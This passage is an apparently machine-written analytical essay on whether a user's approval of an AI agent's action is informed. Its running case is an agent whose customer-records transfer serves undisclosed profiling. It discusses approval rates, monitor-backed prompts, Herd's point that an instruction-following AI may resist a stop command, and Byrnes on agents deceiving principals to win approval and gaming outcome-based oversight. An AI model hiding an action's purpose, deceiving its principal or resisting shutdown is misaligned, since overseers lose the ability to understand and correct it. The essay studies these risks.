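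Millum and Bromwich would be more likely to accept her approval. Nadia knows that she is letting the agent send these records to this company, and on their view she may not need to know why, just as someone can lend a car without knowing where the driver is going. However, their rule against withholding known information is hard to apply to an agent, whose plan may include the profiling although nobody at the company that provides it knows about this particular transfer. (The fair transaction account would put more weight on what Nadia stands to lose.)

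Those who think research and care overlap would ask what the transfer does. If the marketing company also emails the offer, Nadia's belief is partly true, and her only mistake is thinking that sending the offer was the transfer's whole purpose. Similarly, Anna was right to expect good care from her trial but wrong about how her first drug was chosen.

Appelbaum's view fits this case best. Unlike the car owner, who has no particular stake in the journey, Nadia gave the agent a task and approved the transfer as part of it. If the transfer serves something else, her approval shouldn't count as permission for that.

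Even if Nadia understood everything, her approval might not be enough, because the records are about other people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders who have never dealt with it. The closest case in trials is a relative who enrols someone with dementia, but the relative is supposed to act for the patient's sake, while Nadia is acting for the sake of her shop. She wouldn't gain the right to agree for her customers by learning from a better prompt what will happen to their data.

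### How much an approval tells us

Suppose that 90% of the actions an agent proposes serve the user, and that people approve 95% of those actions and 85% of the ones that don't. Out of 1,000 proposed actions:

- 900 serve the user, and people approve 855 of them.
- 100 do not serve the user, and people approve 85 of them.
- Of the 940 approved actions, 855 serve the user, which is 91%.

So someone who was 90% confident that an action served the user should be only 91% confident after seeing that the user approved it. A refusal is more informative. Users refuse 60 actions, 15 of which don't serve them, so a refusal raises the chance that an action doesn't serve the user from 10% to 25%.

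The high approval rate isn't the problem in itself. If people approved 95% of the good actions and only 5% of the bad ones, an approval would raise confidence from 90% to over 99%. What matters is the ratio between the two rates. In odds form:

odds after approval = odds before × (approval rate for good actions ÷ approval rate for bad actions)

With 95% and 85%, the ratio is about 1.12, so the odds rise only from 9 to about 10.

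The formula also shows why misreading a purpose is so damaging. Nadia believes the transfer is for sending the offer, so she would approve it whether or not that was true. For actions like this one, the two rates are equal and the ratio is 1, so we can't learn anything from her approval about whether the transfer serves the purpose she had in mind.

More approvals don't necessarily justify more confidence. If ten people judged an action independently at the rates above and all approved it, confidence would rise from 90% to about 96%. But ten approvals from Nadia aren't independent, because she would probably misread the same request in the same way each time.

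These rates are invented, but Anthropic's figures are similar. Users of its coding agent approved 97% of prompts overall, and its paid testers approved 86% of planted dangerous commands. If both rates held for the same people, an approval would again raise confidence from 90% to about 91%. But the two rates come from different groups, and the planted commands may not resemble the mistakes agents usually make.

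### Checking that the approver understands

One response is to make sure people know what an action is for before counting their approval. Explaining to patients why trials work as they do lowered their scores for therapeutic misconception, and a similar approach might work for agents.

Hossain and colleagues tested better prompts with 80 unpaid volunteers, assigning each one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column of the table shows the formula above applied to their results.

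| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Confidence after approval, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 94% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 95% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 96% |
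| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 97% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising the same facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but the estimated effect on unsafe approvals was uncertain enough to include no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the new layout or the log. The study measured whether people understood the situation and made the right decision, not specifically whether they knew what the agent was trying to do.

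A strength of this approach is that the prompt relies on a separate monitor's record of what the agent does and where each file came from, rather than on the agent's own account. Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without human reviewers. It detected 89.2% of the violations in their benchmark, and when it could block actions, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

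But careful review takes time. The median decision took twice as long with the best prompt as with the simplest, and people found the work more demanding. Nadia might spend half a minute reviewing a transfer of customer records, but not every step the agent takes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes asking people only when an agent departs from its expected path, but says where to set the threshold is an open question.

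Understanding may also not be enough to protect people. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) that people who know how a social robot influences them may still be unable to resist that influence. They think a robot's physical presence makes resisting harder, so the problem may be smaller for an agent that only sends text.

Some actions will be too difficult for the approver to understand. Christiano described to 80,000 Hours an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them. Nadia's case is much easier, since she needed only one sentence about the profiling to understand what she was agreeing to.

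### Approval plus the power to stop

Another response is to accept that people will sometimes approve things by mistake and make sure they can correct the AI afterwards. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* (2024), Herd distinguishes value alignment, where an AI has values close to humanity's, from "personal intent alignment", where it does what particular people want in the short term. Herd thinks the second is easier because it doesn't have to be exactly right at the start. People can tell the AI to explain its motives, and they can adjust those motives or shut it down. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that an AI which follows instructions safely leaves much more room for error than one whose long-term goals we would have to trust completely.

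This is a good answer to many small misreadings. If the agent had put Nadia's customers on the wrong mailing list, she could notice and tell it to take them off. But it doesn't help much with the transfer, because stopping the agent doesn't get the records back. She may also never learn about the profiling, and so have no reason to stop the agent.

The power to stop can also fail for technical reasons. Herd points out that an AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to resist a stop command, because stopping would prevent it from finishing. Developers could tell it to prioritize accepting the next instruction, but shutting down would prevent that too. Herd therefore suggests ranking shutdown first, future instructions second and the current task third, but admits this feels like "a clumsy hack".

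Herd also suggests telling an AI to "do what I mean and check", which includes predicting the results of major requests before carrying them out. An agent that did this well would have told Nadia about the profiling and asked whether she wanted it. Such a check usefully adds to the power to stop, but it again relies on the agent to describe its own action correctly.

### Acting on what the principal would endorse

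A third response is to rely less on what people approve and more on what they would approve if they understood. An agent following Christiano's idea of approval upon reflection would predict that Nadia would object to the profiling, so it would find another way to send the offer. It wouldn't matter that she was likely to misread the prompt.

The agent might get approval by changing Nadia's mind or deceiving her. Steven Byrnes discusses this danger in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Abram Demski. The proposed solution is to judge each plan by the person's present views. Nadia might approve of the plan after being deceived, but her present self would reject a plan to deceive her.

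Byrnes describes two problems with making this work. No person could evaluate all the plans an AI considers, so the AI would need a learned substitute for a person's judgement, and the substitute might judge differently. It would also be limited by what that person knows, and might be useless for judging an unfamiliar technology. Byrnes is interested in the idea but says he doesn't know whether it can lead to safe AI.

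Training on approval raises similar problems. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) suggests that the hard part of using MONA for something like content recommendation would be building an approval signal that captures "genuine user value" instead of engagement. An overseer who judges actions by their results gives the AI a reason to game those results again, while one who checks only whether the AI followed the right process may be too restrictive.

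The more an agent relies on what its principal would endorse, the more it has to know about her values. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025) argues that because instructions are ambiguous and sometimes conflict, an AI has to work out how people would want it to interpret them, and when to refuse a request they would regret. Doing this thoroughly means working out people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. The post argues that if the AI does less than this, its aims will eventually diverge from theirs.

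In a reply to the post, Herd agrees that long-term intent alignment is mostly incoherent, because people don't have many long-term intentions, but thinks an AI can follow instructions as people meant them in the short term. This seems right for Nadia. To predict that she wouldn't want her customers profiled, an agent needs to know a little about her and about shop owners in general, not everything she values.

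In a harder case, Nadia might object to the profiling at first, accept it after hearing how much money it would bring in, and object again after talking to a customer. An agent would have to decide which of these responses counts as her informed view. Christiano worried that thinking about a question for a very long time could change a person's priorities, and was more comfortable with what she would say after a few hours of ordinary thought. That limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle which facts she should hear in that time.

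Predicting that someone would agree is also different from asking her. An agent that acts on its prediction bypasses Nadia's choice even if the prediction is right, like the surgeon who removes an appendix without asking. If the prediction is wrong, she also loses the chance to correct it beforehand. Predictions are therefore better for ruling actions out than for replacing her permission. An agent could use them to drop a transfer she would probably reject, and still ask her before sending anything she can't get back, stating the purpose in one plain sentence.
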